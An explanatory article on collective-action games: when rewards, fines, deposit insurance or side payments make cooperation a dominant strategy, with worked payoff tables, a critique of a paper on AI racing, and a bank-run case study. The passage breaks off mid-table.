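# When cooperation becomes the dominant strategy: stakes, winner-take-all prizes and side payments in collective-action games

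## When defecting is dominant and when cooperating is

A collective action problem is a situation in which several parties would all do better if they all held back or contributed, but each has its own reason not to. Overfishing, pollution and arms races are familiar examples, and the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* applies the same reasoning to the companies and states that develop artificial intelligence. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they analyse these problems mathematically by listing what each party receives under every combination of choices. They call the choice that serves the group "cooperation" and the choice that serves only the chooser "defection".

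A choice is a dominant strategy if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. It is weakly dominant if it sometimes only ties. In the best-known collective action problems, defection is dominant for everyone, so even a player who understands the common interest and trusts all the others to serve it gains by defecting. Fines, subsidies, insurance schemes and treaties are attempts to change these payoffs. Some changes only stop defection from being dominant. A player's best choice then depends on what the others do, and several outcomes are possible, often including universal defection. Making cooperation dominant is a stronger result because players then don't need to predict what others will do, but it usually takes a larger or better-targeted change.

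### Greed, fear and four games

A two-player game is enough to show the structure. Each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs in a standard example, and the other player faces the same payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

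The letters stand for the traditional names of the payoffs, which *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives as temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. Defecting is dominant because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

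Each of the two comparisons has a name. Greed is T minus R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, here 2. Fear is P minus S, the loss from cooperating when the other defects, here 1. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, use the words strictly for these differences between payoffs, with no claim about anyone's emotions. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p can expect to gain

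p × greed + (1 − p) × fear

by defecting. This is a weighted average, so if greed and fear are both positive it is positive for every p, and defection is dominant. If both are negative it is negative for every p, and cooperation is dominant. If the signs differ, the better choice depends on p. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as greed is not positive, and mutual defection is an equilibrium as long as fear is not negative.

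The signs of greed and fear produce four games. The family has no others because of three assumptions, which *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* sets out: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (R > P), a defector does better than the cooperator it meets (T > S), and everyone prefers a partner who cooperates (R > S and T > P). Together these place T and R above P and S, leaving open only whether T exceeds R (greed) and whether P exceeds S (fear).

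| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Harmony game | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both cooperate |

Cutting T from 5 to 2.5 gives the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Defecting against a cooperator now yields less than cooperating, but cooperating with a defector still yields less than defecting, so each player wants to match the other. Cooperating is the better choice only for a player who thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above two-thirds, the value of p at which the formula gives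 zero. Defection is no longer dominant, but two players who distrust each other will still defect and get 1 each.

Raising S from 0 to 1.5 and leaving T at 5 gives chicken, which some authors call the snowdrift game. Each player now wants to do the opposite of the other. A player who is sure that the other will defect cooperates and gets 1.5, while a player who is sure that the other will cooperate defects and gets 5. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, each cooperating one time in five, with an expected payoff of 1.8, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because greed remains, since each player could still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

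Cooperation is dominant only when both changes occur together, with T at 2.5 and S at 1.5. Bruns (2010) mentions new information, unilateral action by one party and deliberate redesign of institutions as ways one game can turn into another.

In classical theory, only the order of the payoffs matters. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a greed of 0.01 makes defection as dominant as a greed of 1,000. Kitts and colleagues show that the sizes can matter a good deal when agents copy their most successful neighbour. They simulated such agents first on a grid and then on a network of 2,400 large US corporations linked by shared directors. In the grid experiment they held R minus P at 8 and varied greed and fear from just above 0 up to 8, so the game was always a prisoner's dilemma. Greed and fear had different effects on how much cooperation survived, and some changes in cooperation persisted after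 the simulated intervention was reversed. (In an aside, the paper describes the stag hunt as the game without fear and snowdrift as the game without greed, but by its own definitions these are swapped.) Since these agents imitate and do not reason about payoffs, the result does not contradict the dominance argument. It does suggest that where players learn from one another over many rounds, reducing greed or fear can be worthwhile even if the reduction is too small to change the game.

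### How large a reward or fine has to be

Suppose an outside body pays every cooperator a reward r, whatever the other player does. R and S both rise by r, so greed and fear both fall by r. A fine of r on every defector has the same effect on greed and fear, because it lowers T and P by r. Defection stops being dominant once r exceeds the smaller of greed and fear, and cooperation becomes dominant once r exceeds the larger. In the standard example, these thresholds are 1 and 2.

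A sum between the thresholds leaves neither strategy dominant. With a fine of 1.5, the payoffs become T = 3.5, R = 3, P = −0.5 and S = 0. This is a game of chicken, in which each player would most like to defect and pay the fine while the other cooperates. If fear were larger than greed, a sum between the thresholds would produce a stag hunt instead.

The payment can depend on what the partner does. Compensation paid only to a cooperator whose partner defected raises S, and must exceed fear. A bonus for mutual cooperation raises R, and must exceed greed. Offering both, each above its threshold, makes cooperation dominant, and if both players then cooperate, nobody claims the compensation. Fines have a similar advantage over rewards, because nobody has to pay a fine that deters all defection, while a reward that works must be paid to every cooperator.

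Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied group cooperation experimentally, objects in *Social Dilemmas* (1980) that rewards and policing use up resources, sometimes more than the group gains from cooperating. In the standard example, each player gains 2 (R minus P) when both cooperate instead of both defecting. An inspection system that cost each player 2.5 would leave them with 0.5 each, less than the 1 they would get if both defected. The objection is weaker for rewards that only move money from one member of the group to another, because the group as a whole then loses only the cost of monitoring and collection.

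### Four things that "stakes" can mean

"Stakes" can refer to several quantities, which affect greed and fear differently. People who discuss arms races, climate or AI often argue that high stakes make cooperation harder, or that they should make it easier.

"The stakes" may refer to the scale of all the payoffs. Multiplying all four by the same positive number does not change which strategy is dominant. With T = 5,000, R = 3,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0, greed is 2,000 and fear is 1,000, both still positive, so defecting remains dominant. A stag hunt likewise stays a stag hunt, with the same two-thirds threshold. Scaling up the payoffs does weaken remedies of fixed size, such as a fine of 2.5, which is ample in the original game but negligible in the enlarged one.

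It may instead refer to what the winner gains. A bigger prize for the player who defects alone raises T and increases greed by the same amount, but leaves fear unchanged. Shrinking the prize until T falls below R removes greed, so defection is no longer dominant, but this change alone only turns the game into a stag hunt.

If the loser's payoff, S, falls from 0 to −100, fear rises from 1 to 101. Defection was already dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, so the only change there is that the reward or fine needed to make cooperation dominant rises from just over 2 to just over 101. The effect on behaviour is more direct in the stag hunt, where the confidence a player needs before cooperating rises from two-thirds to about 99.5 per cent. Players who would all prefer mutual cooperation may then fail to achieve it.

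The winner's gain and the loser's loss often come as a pair. The winner's advantage is the difference between what the two receive, T minus S when one player defects alone, and a little algebra ties it to the rest of the game:

greed + fear = (T − S) − (R − P)

Cooperation is dominant only if both terms on the left are negative, which requires the winner's advantage to be smaller than the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the standard example, the advantage is 5 and the gain is 2. In the harmony game, the advantage is 1. But a small advantage is not sufficient. With T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 2.5, the advantage is also 1, yet greed is still positive and the game is chicken.

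Finally, the stakes may be a shared loss. If a defection by either player brings a catastrophe on both, T, P and S all fall by the same amount, which reduces greed and leaves fear unchanged.

### More than two players

With many players, each player's payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate. The economist Thomas Schelling diagrammed this in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), for games in which everyone has the same two choices and the same payoffs, and only the number of people making each choice matters. The horizontal axis shows how many others cooperate. One curve shows the payoff from defecting, and another shows the payoff from cooperating.

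The vertical gap between the curves is the gain from defecting. At the left end, where nobody else cooperates, the gap corresponds to fear, and at the right end, where everyone else cooperates, it corresponds to greed. With only one other player, the axis has two points, and the diagram contains P and T on one curve and S and R on the other. A larger group has points in between, where the gap can be wider than at either end. To make cooperation dominant, a uniform reward or fine must therefore exceed the largest gap anywhere along the axis.

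In Schelling's many-player prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, however many others cooperate. Both payoffs rise as more of the others cooperate. Everyone therefore defects, although all would do better if all cooperated. Schelling also defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than they would if everybody defected, even when everyone outside the group defects.

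Dawes gives the same structure an algebraic form, and calls it a social dilemma. Let D(m) be a defector's payoff when m players cooperate, and C(m) a cooperator's payoff when m players cooperate, counting that cooperator. A game with N players is a social dilemma if

D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1, and D(0) < C(N).

The first inequality makes defection dominant, and the second makes universal defection worse than universal cooperation. In one of his examples, each of five people can keep $8 or have the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Everyone gets $12 if all give, compared with $8 if all keep. But each person gets $8 more by keeping than by giving, however many others give. Schelling's k is 4 here, because four givers receive $9 each from one another, while three receive only $6. To make giving dominant, a reward has to exceed $8 per person, twice the $4 that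 each person gains when everyone gives.

Dawes's definition requires defection to be dominant, so any reward or fine that ends that dominance also ends the dilemma. Players may still fail to cooperate, as the stag hunt shows, because defecting is the better choice there if they expect others to defect. Van Lange et al. (2013) note that researchers have since offered a range of other definitions.

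Real people also cooperate more than they would if they cared only about money. In an experiment that Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee published in 1977, groups of eight played a game once. Each member received $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected, and defecting always paid $8 more than cooperating. Even so, 72 per cent cooperated in groups that could talk beforehand, against 31 per cent in groups that could not. Dawes argues that people care about conscience, norms and the welfare of others as well as cash. Whether defection is dominant for an actual person, firm or government therefore depends on everything that party values, and a table of profits or military advantages may leave some of it out.

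Schelling then moves the curves until they cross, which produces many-player versions of the two-player games. If cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate, and defecting is better when many do, the curves meet at an equilibrium where some people cooperate and others defect, as in chicken. His example is carrying a tow cable in the car. A stranded driver needs somebody nearby to have one, but there is little point in everybody having one. When both curves rise to the right, everyone would still be better off at a higher level of cooperation than at this equilibrium. A few defectors who agreed to switch would gain, but some of the existing cooperators could then defect and undo the gain.

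If defecting pays when few others cooperate and cooperating pays when many do, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt: everyone defects or everyone cooperates. Schelling suggests the example of visible weapons, which a person may want to carry if everyone else does but not if nobody does. In such games, a group of size k gains by cooperating even if no one follows, but it takes a larger group, big enough to reach the point where the payoffs to cooperating and defecting are equal, to make cooperating the better choice for everyone else.

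These cases may differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in population size. If payoffs depend on absolute numbers, a community large enough to reach the crossing point has two equilibria, while a smaller one with the same curves faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling's important distinction is between improvements that hold by themselves once people expect them and improvements that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way of binding choices together. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken are both of the second kind. Defection isn't dominant in chicken, but a player still gains by defecting when the other cooperates. In the stag hunt, he thinks communication may be enough, because nobody has a reason to defect once everyone expects cooperation. This may be too hopeful for the two-player version above. A player who intends to defect gets 2.5 if the other cooperates and only 1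 otherwise, so even that player has a motive to promise cooperation, which makes the promise weak evidence of what the player will do.

Organisation can also change the game even when individual payoffs stay the same. Schelling divides a population in a many-player prisoner's dilemma into two equal blocs, each choosing for all its members, and finds that the blocs may face any of the four games. Dawes's giving game, enlarged to ten people, shows the most favourable case. A person deciding alone still gains $8 by keeping. If two blocs of five decide instead, each member receives $27 when both blocs give. When one gives and the other keeps, each giver receives $12 and each keeper $23, and when both keep, everyone receives $8. Greed ($23 − $27) and fear ($8 − $12) are both −$4, so giving is dominant for each bloc. However, each bloc must be able to hold its members to the decision.

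### Is universal dominance necessary?

A recent attempt to turn this theory into a general diagnosis comes from Ali Dasdan, a technology consultant. In a working paper, Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives five conditions that he holds to be necessary and sufficient for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- several independent decision-makers, none of whom can solve the problem alone;
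- a choice between cooperating and defecting, in which defection harms others;
- a "dominance property": defection pays each player more, whatever the others do;
- universal cooperation is better for every player than universal defection;
- obstacles to enforcement, such as the lack of an authority or of a way to verify compliance.

Dasdan's theorem takes the structure of players and harmful choices as given. It states that dominance, the collective loss and the obstacles to enforcement are together necessary and sufficient for universal defection to be the only equilibrium, to be stable, to be worse for all than universal cooperation, and to persist. These conditions are clearly sufficient for a single bad equilibrium, but it is more doubtful that dominance is necessary. Dasdan argues that if defection is not dominant for some player, cooperation "can be" a best response and further equilibria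 become possible. To prove necessity, he would have to show that without dominance at least one of the listed results always fails, and a small example shows that they can all still hold.

Let player 1 have T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and player 2 have T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

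The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. Player 1 has a greed of 1 and a fear of 1, so defection is dominant. Player 2 has a greed of −1 and a fear of 1, as in a stag hunt, and would do best to cooperate if player 1 cooperated. But player 2 can see that player 1 will defect, so player 2's best reply is to defect too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives both players a payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation would give player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 3. If enforcement is as difficult as Dasdan supposes, this game has every feature of his tragedy, even though only one player has a dominant strategy.

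The claim does hold in symmetric games, where everyone has the same payoffs and only the number of cooperators matters. If mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a two-player game, greed must be positive, because otherwise mutual cooperation would also be an equilibrium. Fear must be positive too. If it were negative, a player would gain by leaving mutual defection. If it were zero, a player would lose nothing by cooperating against a defector, so one player cooperating and the other defecting would be another equilibrium. Since greed and fear are both positive, defection is dominant.

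For a larger group, the argument can use Schelling's diagram. Suppose cooperating gives at least as high a payoff as defecting at some point, and take the rightmost such point, where m others cooperate. If this is the right-hand end of the diagram, universal cooperation is an equilibrium. Otherwise, consider the outcome with exactly m + 1 cooperators. Each cooperator sees m others cooperating and has no reason to switch. Each defector sees m + 1 and prefers to keep defecting, so this outcome is an equilibrium with some cooperation. Therefore, if universal defection is the only equilibrium, the defection curve must lie above the cooperation curve everywhere.

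The players Dasdan studies are not symmetric. His model of working hours has firms of different sizes, and his account of AI covers laboratories, universities, states and open-source communities. A single player for whom defecting is dominant may be enough to lead others to defect when they would have preferred to cooperate. Asymmetry can also reduce the total reward needed to bring about cooperation. In the example, a reward of 1.1 offered to player 1 alone makes cooperation dominant for that player only. Player 2 then cooperates because it is the best reply, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

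The paper is also loose about the size of the incentives. Dasdan rates the strength of dominance by "existential stakes", by which he mostly means how much the loser loses. He rates the stakes as low for a hockey player who wears a helmet while others do not, and extreme for a state that falls permanently behind in AI. He also marks the dominance condition as met for bank runs, although withdrawing is the better choice there only if others withdraw. Elsewhere he suggests the ratio (T − R)/(R − P) as a measure of difficulty, and reads a value below 1 as a sign that coordination is feasible. But if T in the standard example were 3.1, the ratio would be 0.05 and defection would still be dominant. The ratio also leaves out fear.

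For AI governance, he names three ways to stop racing ahead from being the dominant strategy, but doubts all of them. International agreements could reduce security competition between the major powers, lowering both what a state gains by leading and what it risks by holding back, but he expects no state to trust its rivals to comply. Profit sharing would reduce the winner's gain. He cites the windfall clause, a proposed promise by AI developers to distribute exceptional profits, but objects that firms would have to commit before the competition begins and that the winner would keep its military and political advantages. Proof that advanced AI endangers even the winner would also lower T, but conclusive proof might not come until the disaster happens.

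This last route is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dasdan's argument. To show that a race is bad for everyone, he argues that haste makes the expected value of winning negative even for the winner. If that were also true of a developer who races while all the others hold back, T would be below R for anyone who believed it, and racing would not be dominant. His conditions are consistent only if the danger comes mainly from the haste of a contested race, which lowers P, and much less from one developer racing alone.

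## How deposit insurance removes the reason to run

In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because they expect the bank to fail, and their withdrawals can cause that failure. Leaving money in the bank is cooperation, and withdrawing early is defection. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) gave the standard explanation of why even a sound bank is open to runs. They also showed that government insurance can make leaving the money in place a dominant strategy. By the Cato Institute's count, the number of countries with national deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their article.

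### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

Diamond (2007) explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* that banks make loans they cannot sell quickly at a high price. Yet they let depositors withdraw at any time. In the paper's model, every depositor starts with one unit of wealth. A unit invested for two periods grows to Y, more than 1, but a unit taken out after one period is worth only 1. The low early value could reflect an interrupted project or the cost of selling in a hurry. After the first period, each depositor learns privately whether they need their money now or can wait. Nobody else can check, so no insurer can sell a policy that pays only the people who need money early.

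A bank can provide this insurance by promising a fixed amount c, a little more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early and dividing whatever is left among those who wait. Suppose that investments double if held to the end, half the depositors need their money early, and c is 1.1. If only that half withdraws, everyone who waits gets 1.8. A person investing alone would get 1 if they needed the money early and 2 if not. People who dislike risk enough will prefer the bank's terms, which give them 0.1 more if they need the money early and 0.2 less if they don't.

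If a fraction f of all deposits leaves early, each depositor who waits receives

Y(1 − cf) / (1 − f)

until the bank runs out of assets. In this example, the amount stays above 1.1 until about 82 per cent of deposits have gone. Beyond that point, even a depositor with no need for the money does better by joining the queue. There are therefore two equilibria: either only those who need their money withdraw, or everybody does. Diamond and Dybvig point out that anything that leads depositors to expect a run can start one, including a poor earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots. A bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 to early withdrawers, but its depositors would then be no better off than if they had invested alone.

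### A bank with two depositors

A smaller example shows the run in terms of greed and fear. Two people each deposit 100, and neither needs the money before next year. The bank could sell its assets for 140 now or 240 next year, but it cannot sell only part of them. If one depositor withdraws now, the bank sells everything, pays out 100 and has 40 left for the other. If both withdraw now, they share the 140.

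| | The other waits | The other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor waits | R = 120 | S = 40 |
| Depositor withdraws | T = 100 | P = 70 |

Greed is −20 and fear is 30, so the game is a stag hunt. A depositor does better by waiting if they think the other is more than 60 per cent likely to wait. If the bank could sell part of its assets, as in the original model, it would sell five-sevenths of them to pay a lone withdrawer, and the rest would grow to about 69 for the depositor who waited. That is slightly less than 70, so the game remains a stag hunt, but fear is much smaller.

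Withdrawing is not dominant in either version, contrary to Dasdan's classification. It would be dominant if the bank were insolvent. Suppose the assets will fetch only 160 next year. Two depositors who wait get 80 each, while a lone withdrawer still gets 100. Greed rises to 20, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Lecture 3*, a set of teaching notes on bank runs, draws the same distinction between panics, where withdrawing is best only if enough others do it, and runs on insolvent banks, where it is best whatever others do.

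Suppose an insurer now guarantees at least 105 to anyone who waits and 100 to anyone who withdraws. As before, the assets will be worth 240 next year.

| Outcome | A depositor who waits gets | A depositor who withdraws gets | The insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 120 | – | 0 |
| One withdraws | 105 | 100 | 65 |
| Both withdraw | – | 100 | 60 |

Waiting now pays 20 more than withdrawing if the other depositor waits and 5 more if the other depositor withdraws, so waiting is the dominant strategy. Because both depositors wait, the insurer pays nothing.

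The extra 5 makes waiting strictly dominant. If the insurer guaranteed only 100 to those who wait, a depositor who expected the other to withdraw would get 100 whether they waited or withdrew. Waiting would be only weakly dominant, and a run would remain an equilibrium, since neither depositor could gain by waiting while the other withdrew. A short delay in paying claims would then be enough to give depositors a reason to run again. The required sum is so high because the insurer also guarantees money to people who withdraw. Without that guarantee, two depositors who ran would get 70 each, and any guarantee above 70 for those who wait would make waiting dominant.

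The insurer's costs also depend on whether the bank is solvent. If the bank's assets were worth only 160 next year, the same guarantee would still keep both depositors from running, but the insurer would have to pay them a total of 50 even without a run.

### Why the power to tax matters

Banks can also defend themselves against runs by stopping payouts after a certain number of withdrawals. In the larger example, a bank that stops after 60 per cent of deposits have been withdrawn can still pay at least 1.7 to everyone who waits, so nobody withdraws without needing to. Any limit between 50 and about 82 per cent makes waiting the dominant strategy for depositors who can wait. But this works perfectly only if the bank knows in advance how many depositors will need their money. If that number varies, the bank may turn away some who need it.

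Diamond and Dybvig's second proposition is that government insurance also solves this problem, because with a suitable tax behind it, it produces the best possible sharing of risk as a dominant-strategy equilibrium. The government can set the tax after seeing how many people have withdrawn, while the bank must pay each person in the queue without knowing how many will follow. Suppose 90 per cent of depositors withdraw 1.1 each. The government in effect taxes back 0.1 from each of them and puts the money into the bank, which needs to liquidate only 90 per cent of its investments. The remaining tenth grows to 2 for each person who waited. A depositor who can wait therefore gets 2 by waiting and only 1, after tax, by running.

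Taxation also makes the promise credible. A private insurer can pay claims only from its reserves, so it would need enormous reserves to guarantee a whole banking system. A government can promise to raise the money through taxes if necessary. When normal withdrawals are predictable, it never has to collect the tax, so even a badly designed one would work. When withdrawals vary unpredictably, the government must sometimes collect it, and Diamond and Dybvig concede that a harmful enough tax could leave people worse off than having no insurance.

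They left room for small-scale private insurance, limited to the value of the collateral the insurer can put up. Wack (2026), in *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*, reports that a consortium of US community banks plans to insure deposits above the $250,000 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees. Sceptics point to the uneven record of earlier private schemes.

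### How insured and uninsured depositors behave

Studies of individual accounts support the main prediction that insured depositors are less likely to run. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) followed depositors at a solvent Indian bank that suffered a run after a neighbouring bank failed. Depositors above the insurance limit were the most likely to run. But insurance was "only partially effective", and depositors' social networks and relationships with the bank also affected who withdrew. In *A Tale of Two Runs*, Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) studied a bank in real danger, whose activities the central bank had publicly restricted. Uninsured depositors were again far more likely to run, and so were the bank's own staff.

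The most detailed figures come from a US bank with about $2 billion in assets that failed after the 2008 financial crisis. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) reconstructs the daily balance of every account at the bank. It counts an account as liquidated if it lost at least three-quarters of its balance and stayed that low for 61 days. The table shows how much more often uninsured accounts were liquidated than otherwise similar insured ones.

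| Period | Checking and savings accounts | Term deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, no particular stress | 2.5 points | No significant difference |
| December 2008 to May 2009 | 7 points | 8.2 points |
| After regulators' public order against the bank | 18 points | 14.7 points |

People with large balances may also follow financial news more closely, so insurance may not explain the whole gap. The US raised its insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in October 2008, which provides a second test. Among deposits that gained cover, the chance of liquidation over 36 days fell from 5.1 to 4.7 per cent, and for term deposits it fell from 8.1 to 5.1 per cent. The effect is modest, and other emergency measures the government took at about the same time may have contributed to it.

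Two other findings are relevant to how large a guarantee has to be. Uninsured depositors who withdrew often took out far more than the uninsured part of their balance, leaving less than half the insured maximum or closing the account. As the bank neared failure, it also paid more even for fully insured deposits. The FDIC has always given insured depositors access to their money by the Monday after a Friday closure, but Martin and colleagues suggest that depositors may still want compensation for the possible inconvenience, like the extra 5 in the two-depositor example.

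### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology start-ups and failed in March 2023, had little protection of this kind. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, according to Newsmax's *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete With the Big Guys* (2026), an opinion column in favour of a higher limit. Loans made up only 35 per cent of the bank's assets. Most of the rest was in US Treasury and government agency bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022, although they would still pay in full at maturity. Depositors ran, and the trouble spread to Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. The FDIC paid Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in full, even above the insurance limit, and charged the cost to other banks through a special assessment.

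That levy resembles the tax in Diamond and Dybvig's model, except that it fell on other banks rather than on the people who had withdrawn. The timing was also different. To prevent a run, a guarantee has to be in place before depositors decide whether to withdraw, and these depositors had no legal right to the rescue. Diamond and Dybvig warn that when help is discretionary, doubts about whether it will come can start a run.

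The column argues that a higher limit might have saved the bank. French Hill, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, disagrees. *Committee Hearing Should End Calls for Deposit Insurance Increase*, a page from the advocacy group CCAGW, quotes him blaming poor risk management and supervision, and saying that no level of insurance would have made up for them. If the bank could have afforded to hold its bonds to maturity, the run was a stag hunt that insurance might have prevented at no cost. But a bank holding old bonds with low rates may have to pay its depositors higher current rates until the bonds mature. If the resulting losses would have left the bank unable to repay everyone, withdrawing may have been the better choice whatever others did, and a guarantee would only have moved the losses to the insurer.

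### Moral hazard

The usual objection to deposit insurance is that it encourages risk-taking, because someone else bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the two depositors own their bank and can exchange the assets worth 240 next year for a gamble that pays 400 or nothing with equal probability, which is worth 200 on average. Without insurance, each depositor would expect 100 from the gamble, less than the 120 from the safe assets. If each is guaranteed 105, each expects 152.5, the average of 200 and 105. The insurer expects to lose 105, because half the time it has to pay 210.

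Diamond and Dybvig leave this problem out of their model by assuming that the bank's investments are riskless. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that insurance could affect how much risk a bank takes, and expect that insurance would need to be combined with regulation. They also warn that banks expecting a joint bailout would all have reason to take the same interest-rate risk, by funding long-term assets with short-term deposits.

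Martin and colleagues also found that in its last year, when its troubles were public, the failing bank replaced about a third of its deposits with new money, half of which arrived in the final 90 days. Most of the new money came from small financial institutions that found the bank through online lists of interest rates. They placed term deposits just under the insurance limit and earned above-market rates. Across more than 2,000 other banks that faced similar regulatory action, deposits just under the limit also grew while larger ones shrank. Uninsured depositors are supposed to discipline a weak bank by leaving, but their withdrawals have little effect if insured money replaces them. The study does not show that insurance caused the bad loans. Almost 500 US banks failed between 2008 and 2013, which cost the FDIC's fund about $73 billion.

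Supporters of wider insurance reply that most depositors could not discipline a bank anyway. The Newsmax column argues that retirees and small businesses lack the expertise to judge a balance sheet, and that shareholders and managers still have reason to be careful because they lose their investments and jobs when a bank fails. Diamond and Dybvig also note that an insurer can protect depositors and still punish owners and managers. Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete deposit insurance would be better than limited insurance. The evidence on replacement deposits gives this view some support, because it suggests that a limit on coverage preserves less discipline than its defenders hope. It also supports stricter supervision, since insured depositors have little reason to watch the bank.

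### US coverage in 2025 and 2026

The standard US insurance limit was still $250,000 at the end of 2025. In a letter to Congress that December, FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2025) noted that individuals have many ways to get far more cover, but that many depositors don't know about them. One option is a reciprocal deposit network, in which banks exchange portions of large deposits so that each falls under the limit. These networks grew rapidly after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, enacted in 2026, lets banks hold more of these deposits before regulators class them as brokered (National Law Review, *Reciprocal Deposits, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*).

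Congress has also considered raising the limit. A 2025 Senate bill would have insured up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest, which many businesses use for payroll. Large banks opposed it. In March 2026, the bill's sponsors introduced a narrower version, which would give the FDIC six months to choose a limit between $250,000 and $5 million for such accounts (Mueller, *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*, 2026). House Republicans proposed alternatives, including an emergency guarantee programme and a study of whether to raise the limit (ABA Banking Journal, *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills*, 2026). The House was still unconvinced at the end of March (Semafor, *Midsize banks urge action on deposit insurance*, 2026).

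Wider coverage would leave the insurance fund with less money for each insured dollar. The FDIC could respond by charging banks higher premiums or by letting the fund's reserves grow more slowly relative to insured deposits, according to Travis Hill's letter. In June 2026, the agency proposed to cut premiums by $4 billion a year, or roughly a third (Jon Hill, 2026, *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts*).

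## How promised payments can make cooperation dominant

A government that insures deposits is an outside authority that can tax the players. Many prisoner's dilemmas have no such authority, but the players can still promise each other money. A side payment is a transfer, promised before play, that depends on what the players do.

### Two players who pay each other

Suppose each player commits to pay the other an amount h if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, each pays h and receives h, so each still gets R. A player who cooperates with a defector receives h and owes nothing, which raises S to S + h. A player who defects on a cooperator owes h and receives nothing, which lowers T to T − h. If both defect, no money moves. The two comparisons become

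new greed = (T − h) − R = greed − h

new fear = P − (S + h) = fear − h

Cooperation is therefore dominant when h exceeds both greed and fear. In the standard example, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, that means any h above 2. The table gives one player's payoffs when h is 2.5.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
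| Player defects | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now pays 0.5 more against a cooperator and 1.5 more against a defector, so both players cooperate. The two payments cancel, and each player ends with 3. An outside body that paid every cooperator 2.5 would have had the same effect on greed and fear, but it would have spent 5 in total.

A player's own promise doesn't change their incentives, because they owe the money whenever the other player cooperates, whatever they do themselves. Only the promise they receive affects their choice. In an asymmetric game the two promises can differ, and each has to exceed both the greed and the fear of the player who receives it. A promise that exceeds only one of them leaves neither choice dominant, as would a fine of the same size.

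The method also works in groups. In Dawes's five-person giving game, keeping the money always pays $8 more than giving it. If each person promises a little more than $2 to every other person who gives, a giver collects just over $8 from the other four, so giving becomes dominant. When everyone gives, each person pays out as much as they receive.

This works only if the promises are binding, because a player who has already benefited from the other's cooperation would rather keep the money. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, point to property sales and construction, where the parties commonly post performance bonds or place money in escrow with a neutral third party. Sometimes the parties can sign a binding contract to cooperate, and then they don't need side payments. The payments are useful when an escrow agent can see what a party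 did and release money accordingly, but nobody can compel the act itself.

### What an outside payer has to spend

Suppose an outsider wants to get the players to cooperate for as little money as possible, and can offer payments but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, work out the minimum the outsider must spend. They assume only that no player uses a strategy when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. The outsider must be able to see what each player did, and the players must believe that the outsider will pay.

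By their theorem, the cost of making a chosen outcome dominant is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from it alone. For mutual cooperation in a two-player game, that gain is the player's greed, so the cost in the standard example is 2 + 2 = 4.

Fear adds nothing to the payer's cost because the payer can offset it by promising a payment that nobody ends up claiming. Suppose the payer offers each player 2 if both cooperate, and 1.5 to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

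| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
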